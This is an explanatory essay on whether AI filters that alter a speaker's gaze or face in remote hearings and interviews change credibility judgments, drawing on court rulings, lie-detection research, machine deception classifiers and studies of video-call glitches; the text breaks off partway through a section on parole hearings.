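# AI-altered nonverbal cues and credibility judgments in remote hearings and interviews

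## What is demeanor, and why do institutions judge people by it?

Demeanor is how a person looks and sounds while speaking, as distinct from what they say. It includes gaze, expression, posture, tone and hesitation. Judges, employers and investigators have long used demeanor to help them decide whom to believe. They now do much of this in remote proceedings, meaning hearings, interviews or examinations in which at least one participant appears by video or audio link.

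Suppose a witness testifies from home, with the judge's face in the middle of the laptop screen and the camera above it. When the witness looks at the judge, the judge sees someone looking down. The witness then turns on a feature of the video software that redraws their eyes to point at the camera. Now the judge sees a steady gaze, whether the witness is looking at the screen, the keyboard or a page of notes. Software that changes part of a real person's image or voice while that person speaks is called a filter. This filter may have spared an honest witness unfair suspicion, or it may have hidden that the witness was reading answers somebody else wrote. How much either possibility matters depends on how the judge would have used the witness's gaze to assess them.

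A cue is any observable feature that people use to judge honesty, whether or not it is related to lying. A cue is diagnostic if it differs between lies and truths. Averted gaze is a common cue with little apparent diagnostic value. In his speech *Would you believe it?*, UK Supreme Court justice Leggatt (2022) described a survey that asked almost 5,000 people in 75 countries how you can tell that someone is lying. Almost two-thirds said that liars won't look you in the eye. But the largest analysis of actual behavior that he found put the correlation between averted gaze and lying close to zero.

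A credibility judgment is a decision about whether to believe a speaker or a statement. Perceived trustworthiness is how trustworthy the speaker seems, and it can change without changing that decision. The judge in the example might find the witness with the steady gaze more trustworthy and still reject the testimony because the bank records contradict it.

Judging credibility also involves more than detecting lies. Lord Pearce said in a 1968 dissenting speech, quoted in 33 Bedford Row's *The importance of contemporary documents*, that credibility involves "wider problems than mere 'demeanour'". People misremember, and a person who sincerely believes a false account has no lie to reveal. In *Fox v Percy* (2003), the High Court of Australia dealt with a collision between a horse and a van on a country road. One witness was adamant that the van had come to rest on the wrong side. The trial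 judge thought she was honest but mistaken, and he attributed the mistake to the seven years between the accident and the trial.

### Deference to the judge who saw the witness

Appeal judges normally work from a transcript. For much of the twentieth century, British courts treated this as a reason to leave a trial judge's findings of fact alone, a practice lawyers call appellate deference. In a Scottish appeal of 1919, Lord Shaw said that a witness's hesitation, or even the turn of an eyelid, could leave an impression that a transcript could not reproduce. In a 1927 dispute between shipowners, Lord Sumner said that not having seen the witnesses put appeal judges in a "permanent position of disadvantage". Leggatt, who quotes both men, agrees that such impressions exist but objects to the unspoken assumption that they are a reliable guide to honesty.

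The House of Lords heard a subtler version of the argument in *Powell v Streatham Manor Nursing Home* (1935). On this account, a judge who watches the examination and cross-examination gradually forms an impression of the witness, and can see that a wrong answer came from someone who was tired, antagonized or confused. The same answer may look much worse in the shorthand notes. The judge only has to notice that someone is exhausted, which takes no special gift for spotting liars.

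English appeal courts now defend deference to trial judges mostly on grounds other than demeanor. A 2018 Court of Appeal judgment, *R (SS)*, sets out the change, and the family-law blog Suesspicious Minds reproduces its passage on demeanor in *Miss Demeanour and her concertina*. The trial judge has more time to take in the detail of the evidence, a second hearing costs money, and the parties expect the trial to be, in one judge's phrase, "the first and last night of the show".

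The old reason still applies in practice. In *A, B and C (Children)* (2026), the Court of Appeal reviewed a finding that a mother had fractured her baby's arm. Only she or the father could have done it, and both denied it. The trial judge had recorded her impression of every witness. The father was often emotional and "appeared genuinely remorseful" about his past behavior, and the judge took the differences between his written and oral evidence as a sign of growing insight. The mother seemed honest at first, but the judge came to see her failures of memory as a way to avoid hard questions. Lord Justice Baker called this a "paradigm example" of a case that depended on the judge's impression of the witnesses, and he saw no justification for interfering.

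Much of that impression came from what the mother said, since she had given conflicting accounts of when she first noticed the limp arm. The assessment of the father's remorse is harder to check from a transcript. Lord Justice Arnold agreed with the result but said he would have liked a chronological analysis of who was where, when, and what messages passed between them.

### Confrontation by video monitor

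The Sixth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution gives criminal defendants the right "to be confronted with the witnesses against him". In 1895 the Supreme Court explained that the witness must stand face to face with the jurors so that they can judge from his demeanor whether to believe him.

In *Maryland v. Craig* (1990), the US Supreme Court decided whether testimony by television could satisfy that right. Sandra Craig, who ran a kindergarten, was charged with sexually abusing a six-year-old girl who had attended it. The trial court let the girl and three other children testify from a separate room, with the prosecutor and defense counsel present, while the judge, the jury and Craig watched on a monitor. The children could not see Craig, and she could speak to her lawyer electronically throughout.

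The Court held 5–4 that the Constitution does not guarantee a face-to-face meeting in every case. Justice O'Connor's opinion divided confrontation into physical presence, the oath, cross-examination and observation of demeanor by the factfinder. Maryland's procedure removed the child's physical presence before the defendant but kept the other three elements, including a view of the witness, "albeit by video monitor". Before allowing the procedure, a trial judge must hear evidence about the particular child and find that the procedure is necessary to protect that child. The judge must also find that the defendant's presence, not the courtroom in general, would distress the child, and that the distress would be more than nervousness.

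The majority therefore treated the image on the monitor as a view of the witness's demeanor. That was reasonable with the closed-circuit equipment of the 1980s, which could blur or crop a face but could not change the witness's gaze. Because a filter can change it, a jury watching a filtered witness still has the oath and cross-examination that the Court relied on, but sees only part of the witness's actual demeanor.

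### Demeanor findings in asylum cases

The confrontation right belongs to criminal defendants. People seeking asylum in the United States appear in immigration court, where the rules give demeanor a more direct role. An applicant typically gets a single hearing to establish credibility, according to The Regulatory Review's *Video Teleconference Platforms in Credibility Determinations* (2023), and the judge may consider eye contact and fidgeting when assessing it.

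Bradley and Farber (2022) explain in *Virtually Incredible* why these impressions matter so much. People who flee persecution often cannot bring documents with them, and states that persecute their citizens seldom keep honest records of it, so a judge may have only the testimony. The REAL ID Act of 2005 lets the judge base a credibility finding on demeanor, candor and responsiveness, as well as the plausibility and consistency of the story. On appeal, the finding stands unless it is clearly erroneous. Congress authorized video hearings in 1996 without requiring the applicant's consent, and by 2019 one in six immigration hearings took place by video.

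Bradley and Farber propose an immediate ban on adverse credibility findings based on demeanor in any video hearing. They argue that demeanor is a poor guide to credibility even in person, particularly when the judge and applicant come from different cultures, they speak through an interpreter, or the applicant has lived through trauma. Video makes it even less reliable because neither side can make true eye contact. They cite research in which detained people who appeared by video were more likely to face deportation than those who appeared in person. In the longer term, they want the United States to drop demeanor as a criterion in all immigration cases. Until then, they want video hearings on the merits to require the parties' consent, the government to collect better data, and hearings to be recorded so that an appeal body could watch them.

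The proposed ban would cover only negative inferences from demeanor. A judge could not disbelieve an applicant for looking away from the camera, but could still believe one for looking straight into it. This fits the proposal's aim of preventing wrongful refusals of protection. It also means a gaze filter could still help an applicant make a favorable impression.

The Fifth Circuit cited the article in a footnote to a July 2022 asylum decision, as LexisNexis reported in *Ndudzi, Updated* (2022). The citation did not bar judges from relying on demeanor, though, and other American judges have treated the chance to observe it as a protection for the applicant. In a ruling that Justia hosts, the full Ninth Circuit faulted an immigration judge for cutting short a man's testimony about abuse in Nigeria and then disbelieving him. Cutting the testimony short had, among other things, hampered the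 judge's ability to assess the man's demeanor, candor and responsiveness.

### Judges who distrust demeanor

The dispute over the horse and the van is the clearest example of physical evidence overriding a judge's impression of witnesses. Barbara Fox, the rider, and Megan Percy, the driver, each swore she had been on her correct side of the road. The trial judge believed Fox and the friend riding behind her, despite ten meters of skid marks that ran straight back from the van, entirely on its correct side. The New South Wales Court of Appeal reversed his decision, and the High Court of Australia upheld the reversal. The High Court held that an appeal court must allow for the trial judge's advantages, but that incontrovertible facts can show a finding is wrong even when the judge says it rests on credibility.

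The leading opinion then questioned the advantage itself. It cited Lord Justice Atkin's 1924 remark that an ounce of intrinsic merit in the evidence, meaning how well it fits the known facts, "is worth pounds of demeanour". It also noted that judges had become more aware of research suggesting that nobody, including judges, can reliably spot a lie from how a witness looks. The opinion still left in place the rule that Australian appeal courts must respect a trial judge's assessment of witnesses the judge has seen and heard. *The problem with fact finding*, in Bar News, cites a 2020 High Court case that repeats the rule.

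In *SS (Sri Lanka)* (2018), an asylum seeker challenged a tribunal's decision to reject his account of torture. The tribunal had issued its decision more than three months after the hearing, and his lawyers argued that the favorable impression he made in person had faded by then. England's Court of Appeal held that no rule makes a decision unsafe after three months, and that the question is whether the delay caused an unsafe decision.

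Leggatt, then a Court of Appeal judge, used the case to argue against relying on demeanor to judge honesty. In the passage that Suesspicious Minds reproduces, he adopted questions that an earlier judge, MacKenna, had asked in 1973. Does a witness hesitate out of caution, or to gain time to invent something? Is a man who looks the judge straight in the face more truthful than one who looks at the floor, perhaps because he is shy? Leggatt added that such signs are even harder to read when the witness is foreign or speaks through an interpreter. He accepted that nobody can ignore demeanor altogether. But giving it "any significant weight" risks judgments that have no rational basis or that reflect prejudice, and he told judges to check whether what the witness says is consistent with earlier accounts and known facts. This did not help the asylum seeker, who had asked for credit for his demeanor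 and lost because of the inconsistencies in his story.

Later that year, Judge Greensmith relied on this skepticism to settle a dispute about a video link. A woman was to give evidence that her brother had abused her when she was a child, and he objected to any arrangement that would stop him watching her. The judge replied that the court would be very circumspect about demeanor and that the brother should be too, and he allowed the link. Ezra Macdonald and Simon Purkis, barristers writing for Pump Court Chambers, conclude more generally that if demeanor is a poor guide to honesty, being unable to see a witness clearly is no reason to refuse a remote hearing.

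Other English judges still gave demeanor some weight. In *B-M (Children)* (2021), the Court of Appeal heard a mother and stepfather challenge findings that they had abused her daughters. They argued that the trial judge had relied too heavily on the manner of one girl, whose evidence the judge had called "powerful and compelling". Lord Justice Peter Jackson held that the remarks on demeanor in *R (SS)* were obiter, meaning they were not part of the reasoning that decided the case and so did not bind other courts. He wrote that no judge would properly rely on demeanor alone, but that where few documents exist, a judge may give weight to the impression a witness makes, and with children a judge is expected to consider it. He hoped that future arguments from *R (SS)* in ordinary family cases would get "short shrift".

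The two positions are closer than their tone suggests. Neither lets a judge decide on demeanor alone or requires a judge to ignore it, but they disagree about how much weight it deserves. Jackson's point about missing documents explains why a family judge wants more evidence, but a lack of documents does not make demeanor any easier to interpret. His argument that family courts must also consider what may happen in the future is stronger, because a parent's conduct at a hearing might give some indication of how that parent behaves under strain. Even so, he moves quickly from conduct to "what sort of a person the witness truly is", which again infers character from manner.

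Leggatt returned to the subject in 2022, this time drawing on the research. He polled an audience of about 200, mostly family lawyers, and 85% thought that demeanor may offer important information about honesty. He then told them that people who judge from demeanor are right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. He also described how the belief has affected Muslim women who wear veils. In a 2006 case, a witness agreed to lift her veil in court so that the judge could see her face, and her own barrister, the only man in the room, hid behind an umbrella. In 2013, a London judge ruled that a defendant could not give evidence in a niqab. Leggatt argued that the value of watching a face is an empirical claim, to which precedent does not apply, and that courts should not restrict religious freedom because of that claim without evidence for it. He did not say what the rule on veils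 should be.

Practice in England remains mixed. Farrar's Building, a set of barristers' chambers, reports a case in which a judge criticized a tribunal for judging a witness's credibility largely, if not exclusively, by her demeanor. *He said she said*, by Parklane Plowden, discusses a 2024 clinical negligence case in which the court repeated that demeanor was not especially significant but said it would still consider it.

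### Other reasons to watch a witness live

Judges and lawyers value live testimony partly out of professional habit. In a speech published by Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal, Justice Downes joked that common-law lawyers know oral evidence is vital because countless judges and lawyers have said so. He added that people who have earned a living from hearings would harm their own interests by denying it. But some reasons for observing witnesses live would still hold even if demeanor revealed nothing about lying.

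One reason is solemnity. The US Supreme Court observed that the oath impresses on witnesses the seriousness of what they are doing and exposes them to a penalty for perjury. The Court also cited deterrence, since people find it harder to lie about someone to his face than behind his back. This deterrent depends on the witness seeing the defendant, so a one-way link that hides the defendant removes it, however clearly the jury can see the witness. The Court admitted that the same pressure can upset a truthful victim. It also gave weight to symbolism, because people tend to regard a trial as fair only when the accuser has to face the accused.

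Watching a witness also lets the court respond. A judge who sees that a witness is tired or lost can call a break or ask for a simpler question. In the *B-M* case, the elder girl gave her evidence in short stretches over four days. A cross-examiner can respond to a pause by asking another question, and the answer may contradict something on the record. The pause does not have to be a diagnostic cue to be useful in this way, but the court does have to see it. A filter that hides signs of strain could leave a struggling witness without help, regardless of how it affects her apparent honesty.

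Some judges want to observe people even when they are not testifying. In a 2020 case about a remote hearing, which Pump Court Chambers quotes, the President of the Family Division of the English High Court said that a judge must be able to observe an accused parent throughout, including while the parent listens to other people's evidence. The London judge in the niqab case likewise wanted jurors to see the defendant's reactions. He also wanted everyone at the trial to be able to identify everyone else, which is a sound reason to show a face even to a judge who draws no conclusions from it.

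### Interviewers, parole boards and investigators

Outside court, there are fewer safeguards against deciding on the basis of an impression. Candidates in a video job interview are not under oath or cross-examined, and the interviewer seldom has to explain in writing why one of them seemed evasive. Discrimination law rules out some grounds for rejection, but a candidate will struggle to challenge an employer's vague impression that they came across badly, and the employer may not mention it.

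Parole boards are more like courts in that they usually work from a file and often hold a hearing, but they also have to decide whether a prisoner's remorse is genuine and whether the prisoner will keep promises about the future. This is close to the forward-looking question for which Lord Justice Jackson thought demeanor useful, and a board may have little beyond the prisoner's record to check its impression against.

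Investigators act on demeanor earlier, when they choose whom to question again and whose story to check. A judge may never see a mistake made at that stage, because the investigator has stopped looking elsewhere. Practice does not seem to improve these judgments much. Macdonald and Purkis cite a study in which US federal officers whose jobs required them to detect deceit did no better than untrained undergraduates, although the officers believed that they did.

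## How well can people detect lies from demeanor?

The 54% accuracy rate that Leggatt quoted matches the average in Bond and DePaulo's *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006). They combined 206 studies in which 24,483 people judged whether somebody was lying. In a typical experiment, about 40 people, usually college students, watched or listened to 16 strangers for just under a minute each and called each statement a lie or the truth. The participants had no training and no evidence to check the statements against. Usually half the statements were lies, so guessing would have scored 50%.

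People correctly classified 61% of truths and 47% of lies. The difference comes from truth bias, the tendency to judge more statements in an experiment true than actually are. Bond and DePaulo's judges called about 56% of statements true when only half were. Overall accuracy, the share of all statements classified correctly, therefore depends on how common lying is. Bond and DePaulo estimate that people would be right about 60% of the time where almost nobody lies, and about 48% of the time where almost everybody does.

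The best group of judges in any study scored 73% and the worst scored 31%, but results vary most in studies with few judgments and settle near 54% as the number grows. Bond and DePaulo point out that this four-point advantage over chance is larger than most effects social psychologists study, when measured against how much judges differ from one another. The advantage is real on average, but it can still be too small to rely on in a single case.

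Professionals detect lies about as well as everyone else. In 20 comparisons, police officers, judges, psychiatrists, job interviewers and other supposed experts judged the same statements as laypeople, and the experts had no advantage. Across all the studies, experts averaged 54.5% accuracy and others 53.3%, and most of that gap disappeared once Bond and DePaulo adjusted for differences between the studies. The experts were more suspicious, calling 52% of statements true, compared with 56% for other people.

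Average scores could conceal a few people who are good at detecting lies. In a later analysis, Bond and DePaulo looked at individual scores. Science News' *Lie defectives* reports that the best, at about 75%, was no higher than guessing would have produced. On a short test, some people will score well by luck. If people guess on eight statements, about one in 28 will get at least seven right.

A recent study also found low accuracy. Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026), in *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection*, had 246 people judge true and invented accounts of bad experiences, such as an accident or a crime. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. Participants correctly judged 59% of the true accounts and 38% of the invented ones, an average of 49%. The accounts came from only 14 speakers, so the shortfall from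 the 54% average in Bond and DePaulo's review may reflect who those speakers were. About a quarter of the groups in that review also scored 50% or less.

### What a "lie" verdict is worth

Suppose a hearing officer thinks there is a 30% chance that an applicant is lying. An observer of average ability then watches the applicant and decides that it is a lie. On Bond and DePaulo's figures, observers reach that verdict for 47% of lies and for 39% of truths, since they get the other 61% of truths right. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the verdict points to a lie:

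0.47 / 0.39 ≈ 1.2

To update the estimate, the officer converts the 30% chance to odds (0.30 / 0.70, or 0.43) and multiplies by 1.2. The new odds are 0.52, or a probability of about 34%, which is about four points higher. If the observer had judged the applicant truthful, the ratio would have been 0.53 / 0.61, or 0.87, and the probability of lying would have fallen about three points, to about 27%.

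Those figures reflect words as well as demeanor, because most of the judges could hear the speaker. When people saw video without sound, their accuracy was 50.5%. Combined with how often they judged such clips true, this implies a likelihood ratio of about 1.02 for a "lie" verdict, which would leave a 30% estimate that the speaker is lying at about 30%. In the 2026 experiment the ratio was about 0.94, so a "lie" verdict was, if anything, weak evidence that the speaker was telling the truth.

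More observers would help only if their errors were independent. Even then, it would take 17 observers, all deciding "lie", to raise the officer's estimate that the person is lying from 30% to above 90%. But people who watch the same witness tend to make the same mistakes. Brennen and Magnussen (2020), in *Research on Non-verbal Signs of Lies and Deceit*, cite research showing that such judgments depend more on who is speaking than on who is judging. Some people seem credible whether or not they are lying, and others seem shifty when they are telling the truth. Three judges may therefore agree about a witness because they are all reacting to the same awkward manner.

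### Faint cues and false beliefs

The main review of how liars behave is a 2003 meta-analysis by DePaulo and colleagues, which examined 158 cues. Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer note that nearly 75% of them had no relationship to lying and that most of the rest had only a weak one. Researchers often measure a cue's strength with *d*, the difference between its averages for lies and truths divided by the spread of individual scores. Sporer and Ulatowska (2021), in *Indirect and Unconscious Deception Detection*, report a median *d* of 0.10 across all the cues. If the scores follow bell curves, a cue of that strength would be more pronounced in a randomly chosen lie than in a randomly chosen truth about 53% of the time.

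A few cues were more strongly related to lying. *Unraveling the Misconception About Deception and Nervous Behavior* (Vrij and Fisher, 2020) reports that liars seemed more tense overall (*d* = 0.27) and spoke at a slightly higher pitch (*d* = 0.21). Even these effects may be exaggerated. Brennen and Magnussen describe a 2019 analysis by Luke, who found that researchers had underreported null results and that the literature contained more significant findings than such small studies should produce. His simulations showed that the published results could look as they do even if no cue distinguished liars from truth-tellers.

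The survey that Leggatt described suggests that gaze is the best-known false cue. When researchers in 58 countries asked people how they can tell that someone is lying, averted gaze was the most common answer in 51 of them. Levine (2018), a communication researcher, notes that beliefs about cues cross cultures, religions and languages. In one study that Vrij and Fisher cite, 73% of British police officers named gaze aversion as a cue they used. But when Bogaard, Meijer and colleagues (2016), in *Strong, but Wrong*, asked Dutch officers and students for good signs of lying, only 23% of the officers mentioned gaze aversion, compared with 52% of the students. More of the officers answered "behavior" without saying what kind.

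The belief that liars are nervous is partly right. Liars usually say they felt more nervous than truth-tellers did, but the 2003 meta-analysis found that they moved less and that their gaze was much the same. Vrij and Fisher suggest two reasons. Liars know they may not be believed and try to suppress anything suspicious, while honest people make less effort to control how they come across. Lying can also take mental effort, which reduces gestures and fidgeting. An honest person who fears not being believed may therefore look more nervous than a liar who has prepared for the interview.

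In *An Honest Joker reveals stereotypical beliefs about the face of deception*, Zhou, Jenkins and Zhu (2023) filmed 40 students playing a card game in which they told an opponent that a card was "safe". Sometimes the card was safe but the student wanted the opponent to think otherwise, and so tried to look dishonest while telling the truth. In those cases, students deliberately acted out the false belief about how liars look, putting on stereotypical signs such as averted gaze. Their faces did not show the same pattern when they lied.

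People may detect lies poorly because they look for the wrong signs, or because liars and truth-tellers behave almost identically. Training should help in the first case but would have little to teach in the second. *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) tested the two explanations with a series of meta-analyses. *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection* (Cash, Dianiska and Lane, 2019) summarizes the result: the main problem is the lack of behavioral differences. A gaze filter might therefore stop a judge from holding an averted gaze against an honest witness, but it would not reveal a better cue to lying.

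### Leakage and truth-default theories

Leakage theory holds that lying produces involuntary signs. In 1969, the psychologists Ekman and Friesen proposed that liars must hide both the feelings they are lying about and the feelings that lying causes, such as guilt or anxiety, and that some of these feelings show anyway. They expected the legs and feet to reveal the most and the face the least, because people have more practice controlling their faces. Ekman later emphasized micro-expressions, which are facial expressions of suppressed emotion that last between a twenty-fifth and a fifth of a second.

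If leakage theory is right and observers can read the signs, software that removes those signs should make lies harder to detect. On the 1969 version of the theory, altering only the face should impair detection little, while hiding the body should impair it more. But if micro-expressions are important, a filter that smooths the face could erase the evidence.

Neither version has done well in tests with human observers. In Bond and DePaulo's review, people who saw only the face or only the body could not tell lies from truths, although few studies tested the body alone. Brennen and Magnussen describe an experiment on micro-expression training that included videos of real high-stakes liars. The trained participants scored below chance, as did those who received fake training or none.

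According to Levine's truth-default theory, people normally accept what they hear without considering whether it is true, until something makes them suspicious. *A Survey on the Criteria Used to Judge (Fake) News* distinguishes this passive acceptance from truth bias, the tendency to believe a statement when actively judging it. Because experiments force people to make that judgment, they may understate how readily people believe one another in ordinary life, as Bond and DePaulo acknowledge.

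On this theory, people may become suspicious because of a contradiction, a known motive, a warning from somebody else or an odd manner. If a filter removes the odd manner, people should believe more of what they hear, whether true or false. Their accuracy should barely change, since an odd manner was poor evidence of lying. It may fall slightly, because Levine has also argued that a few transparent liars account for much of the four points by which accuracy exceeds chance, and a filter could help those liars go undetected.

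Experiments that remove the picture altogether offer a rough test of how avatars might affect lie detection. Bond and DePaulo found no significant difference in accuracy between people who watched and heard a speaker, people who only listened and people who read a transcript. Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer's three groups also did equally well, although the researchers had predicted that the picture would make people less accurate, as some earlier studies had found. The results fit truth-default theory better than leakage theory, at least for human observers. They also suggest that removing misleading visual cues will not by itself make people better at spotting lies.

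Bond and DePaulo found that people judged statements to be true less often when they read transcripts than when they watched video with sound. Removing cues can therefore make people more skeptical, perhaps because doubting a transcript feels less rude than doubting a person they can see and hear. A filter that leaves a friendly face on the screen may have a different effect.

### Lies with more at stake

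Liars in most experiments face no consequences, while a witness may face prison or deportation. Critics argue that high stakes would make the signs of lying stronger. Bond and DePaulo could test this in part, because about 40% of the samples included speakers with some incentive to be believed. In experiments that compared the two conditions directly, lies were slightly easier to tell from truths when speakers were motivated (*d* = 0.17). Across all the studies, however, accuracy was about the same with and without an incentive.

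Motivation had a clearer effect on whether speakers looked honest. When people watched video without sound, they judged about 54% of statements from unmotivated speakers to be true, but only 47% of those from motivated speakers. Motivation had no significant effect on whether speakers sounded honest. Bond and DePaulo suggest that speakers who fear being disbelieved resemble the stereotype of an anxious liar, even when they are telling the truth. Having a lot to lose may therefore make honest witnesses look less credible.

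Studies of serious cases give no reason to expect much better. Vrij and Fisher discuss police interviews with people suspected of murder, rape and arson. The suspects' gaze was the same whether they were lying or telling the truth, and they moved less when they lied. Police officers who watched a selection of the tapes thought the truthful suspects seemed more nervous. Brennen and Magnussen also discuss televised appeals by relatives of crime victims, some of whom had committed the crime themselves. In all but one study, viewers' accuracy in judging these appeals was close to chance.

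With realistic material, researchers can use only cases where the truth later came out, a limitation that staged smuggling experiments avoid. In one of the two that Vrij and Fisher describe, some ferry passengers carried a hidden object while strangers approached them, pretending to look for someone. The smugglers felt more nervous than the other passengers but looked less nervous, and observers who relied on signs of nervousness were right only 39% of the time. This is an unusually poor result from one experiment, but it shows that judging by nervousness can be less accurate than chance.

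### Questioning and outside evidence

A better objection is that real judges have more than a one-minute clip to decide from. They can ask questions, read documents and hear from other witnesses, and most experiments exclude all of this. Bond and DePaulo call this a limitation that researchers have not properly addressed.

People rely on outside evidence to discover lies. *In their own words* (Junger, Koning and colleagues, 2023) summarizes earlier research in which people recalled how they had found out that somebody lied to them. Information from third parties exposed 32% of the lies and physical evidence exposed 18%, while people detected only 15% when they heard them. These memories are imperfect and exclude lies that were never discovered, but the pattern is close to appeal judges' reasoning when they prefer contemporary documents to impressions of a witness.

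Junger and colleagues found something similar in a Dutch survey of 2,864 people about fraud, most of it online. Of the 958 who had encountered a fraud but avoided it, 69% said they recognized it from what they knew about fraud. About a quarter mentioned distrust, but people who relied on distrust were more likely to be victims than those who did not. The survey cannot show which caused which, and many online frauds do not involve seeing a face, but the results suggest that knowing how a particular deception works is more useful than being suspicious in general.

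Talking with the speaker does not seem to improve accuracy. In Bond and DePaulo's review, people who took part in the conversation were no better at telling lies from truths than people who watched it, and they were more inclined to believe their partner. Prior exposure to the speaker raised accuracy modestly, from 52% to 56%. Questions help more when the liar has not prepared for them. Cash and colleagues describe a study in which researchers asked unexpected questions, such as a request to draw the layout of a place, which a liar may not be ready for even after rehearsing the story. The researchers could then classify 80% of liars and truth-tellers correctly.

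Witnesses in legal cases often get practice at telling their story, which they may give to the police, then to a lawyer and then in court. Cash and colleagues had people judge statements about simple actions, such as bouncing a ball, that speakers had given either once or three times. Practice made participants more likely to believe both true and false statements, and less able to tell them apart. The lies were trivial, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a trial. Still, if repetition can make a witness more fluent, fluency is a poor guide to honesty.

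This objection is a good reason not to use the 54% figure to estimate how often courts reach the right result. A judge with bank records and a good cross-examiner has far more evidence than a student watching a clip. But the extra accuracy comes from the records and the witness's answers, so it is no reason to think the judge reads faces any better than the student does.

### What people say and how they look saying it

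Words are more informative than behavior, but the difference is smaller than some summaries suggest. Vrij and Fisher report that people were right 63% of the time when they could only hear a speaker and 52% of the time when they could only see one. Those numbers match Bond and DePaulo's adjusted figures for how often people judged statements to be true. Bond and DePaulo's accuracy figures were 53% for sound alone and 50.5% for picture alone.

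The advantage grows when trained people analyze the content systematically. They look for features such as sensory detail, reported conversation and spontaneous corrections ("about two o'clock, no, it was four"), which tend to appear more often in true accounts. *Strong, but Wrong* puts the average accuracy of the two main methods at around 70%. Sporer and Ulatowska also compare training programs, and those that taught content cues had a much larger effect (*d* = 0.73) than those that taught nonverbal cues (*d* = 0.24).

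If a method classed 70% of both lies and truths correctly, its likelihood ratio would be 0.70 / 0.30, or 2.3, and a "lie" verdict would raise the hearing officer's estimate from 30% to 50%. This would be much more useful than the average impression, but half of the "lie" verdicts would still be wrong. Sporer and Ulatowska warn that small studies and selective publication may have inflated the results for verbal cues too. The methods also require careful reading of a transcript or repeated listening, and one recommended training program lasts three weeks, so a judge who listens to a witness once cannot claim the same accuracy.

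Most people also don't know what to listen for. Participants in the 2026 experiment recognized only two of the ten verbal cues the researchers considered diagnostic, coherence and inconsistency. They took spontaneous corrections as a sign of lying, although research links them to truth. Those with more accurate beliefs rated true statements as slightly more credible but were no better at recognizing lies.

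In remote proceedings, a filter that changes only the picture leaves the most useful evidence, the speaker's words, intact. But content analysis would also be harder for the speaker in the first section whose corrected gaze hid a page of notes, because people use different words when they read a prepared answer.

### Can machines see what people miss?

These findings concern human observers, but faces might contain signals that software can detect and people can't because they are too brief or subtle. Zhou and colleagues found some support for this in their card game, where software that measures facial movements detected differences during lies that the students had not noticed. However, their clips lasted about two seconds, and a difference between averages for 40 students does not show that software could identify an individual lie.

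The boldest claim comes from *Artificial Intelligence can Recognize Whether a Job Applicant is Selling and/or Lying* (Suen, Hung and colleagues, 2024), in which 121 real applicants answered five questions on video through a Taiwanese company's hiring platform, with no interviewer present. Afterward, they reported in a confidential questionnaire how much they had promoted themselves honestly, made things up or hidden things. A neural network trained to predict their questionnaire scores from facial expressions and head movements explained between 79% and 92% of the variation, depending on the behavior.

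That result probably overstates how well the system works on people it was not trained on. The researchers cut each recording into 11 five-minute clips, each starting a minute after the last, so neighboring clips shared four minutes of video. They then split the clips at random into training and test sets, but they do not say whether they kept each person's clips in the same set. If they did not, the network could have recognized an applicant's face from training and returned the score it had learned for that person.

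They also ran a better test on 30 applicants whose recordings were not used in training. The network's predictions correlated with the applicants' own scores at between 0.53 and 0.72, explaining roughly 28% to 52% of the variation. Thirty human resources professionals rated the same videos, and their ratings correlated with the applicants' scores at between −0.26 and 0.15. The network clearly did better than the professionals, but with only 30 applicants the estimates are imprecise. For the correlation of 0.53, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.2 to 0.75.

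The new applicants came from the same company and used the same platform. Suen and colleagues did not test the system in another company, a live interview or a courtroom, and they caution that their findings may not apply to other cultures. The comparison with interviewers was also uneven, because the network had learned from 121 people's questionnaire answers while the interviewers had no such practice.

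A more basic problem is that nobody checked whether the applicants' answers were false. The network learned to predict how much deception people admitted to over a whole interview, so it cannot identify which answers were lies. It may have been detecting personality instead. Applicants whom another program rated as more neurotic and less extraverted from their faces also reported inventing more. The researchers present this as evidence that the questionnaire is reliable, but it also means that a system could score well by recognizing anxious, reserved people without detecting any lies. An honest applicant with the same manner would then get a score that suggests deception.

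Other systems also need to be tested on new people. Suen and colleagues cite iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded project in which a virtual border guard questioned travelers and software scored their faces. In a test with 32 volunteers, the software correctly classified about 76% of honest people and 74% of liars. Even if it performed that well at a real border, where one traveler in a thousand was lying, it would flag more than 300 honest people for each liar it caught. Sporer and Ulatowska warn against comparing a classifier's accuracy with a human's, particularly if the classifier was tested only on data it had already seen.

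The job-applicant study does not rule out that faces contain useful information people cannot see. If so, a filter could destroy evidence that software might have used, while a human interviewer on the same call would lose almost nothing.

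## What does an ordinary video link do to credibility judgments?

Even without a filter, a video link changes how a speaker looks and sounds. It crops the body, thins the voice, sometimes freezes the face and may show a bedroom or a prison wall in the background. The fair comparison for a filtered call is therefore an ordinary video call with these flaws.

Research on ordinary video calls measures three outcomes that are easy to confuse. Many experiments measure how favorably observers judge a speaker, such as how trustworthy or hirable the person seems. Studies of court records examine decisions, such as the amount of bail or a deportation order. A few studies measure how accurately people tell lies from truths. A witness can seem less trustworthy by video even though their side wins the case. A judge can also be harsher on everyone who appears by video without being any better or worse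 at telling who is lying.

### Glitches and parole

Connection problems affect about a third of video calls, according to Nature Asia's *Glitchy video calls break down more than just conversation* (2025). In December 2025, Melanie Brucks, Jacqueline Rifkin and Jeff Johnson published a paper in *Nature* on how such glitches affect people's opinions of one another. In one experiment, more than 3,000 people watched recorded job interviews in a setting that imitated a video call, and glitches made them less likely to recommend hiring the candidate. In another, 497 people received health advice from a professional. After a smooth call, 77% said they were confident about working with the professional, compared with 61% after a call with connection problems.

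The glitches did not hide anything the speaker said, because they lasted less than a second and fell in natural pauses, according to Columbia Business School, where Brucks works. Because the researchers inserted the glitches themselves, the quality of the speaker's answers cannot explain the difference in ratings.

Brucks and her colleagues attribute the effect to uncanniness, the eerie feeling people get when a face or voice suddenly stops behaving naturally. When viewers saw a shared screen or slides instead of a person, glitches did not hurt the speaker's ratings, so mere annoyance at the interruption is an unlikely explanation. They also had people rate ten kinds of glitch for uncanniness, and these ratings predicted how much each kind harmed a candidate. Some freezes of under a second seemed eerier than freezes of several seconds. This second test is weaker evidence, because the ten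 glitches also differ in other ways.

The researchers searched the transcripts of 472 real online parole hearings for words indicating a glitch. Prisoners won parole in 60% of the hearings without a glitch and 48% of those with one.

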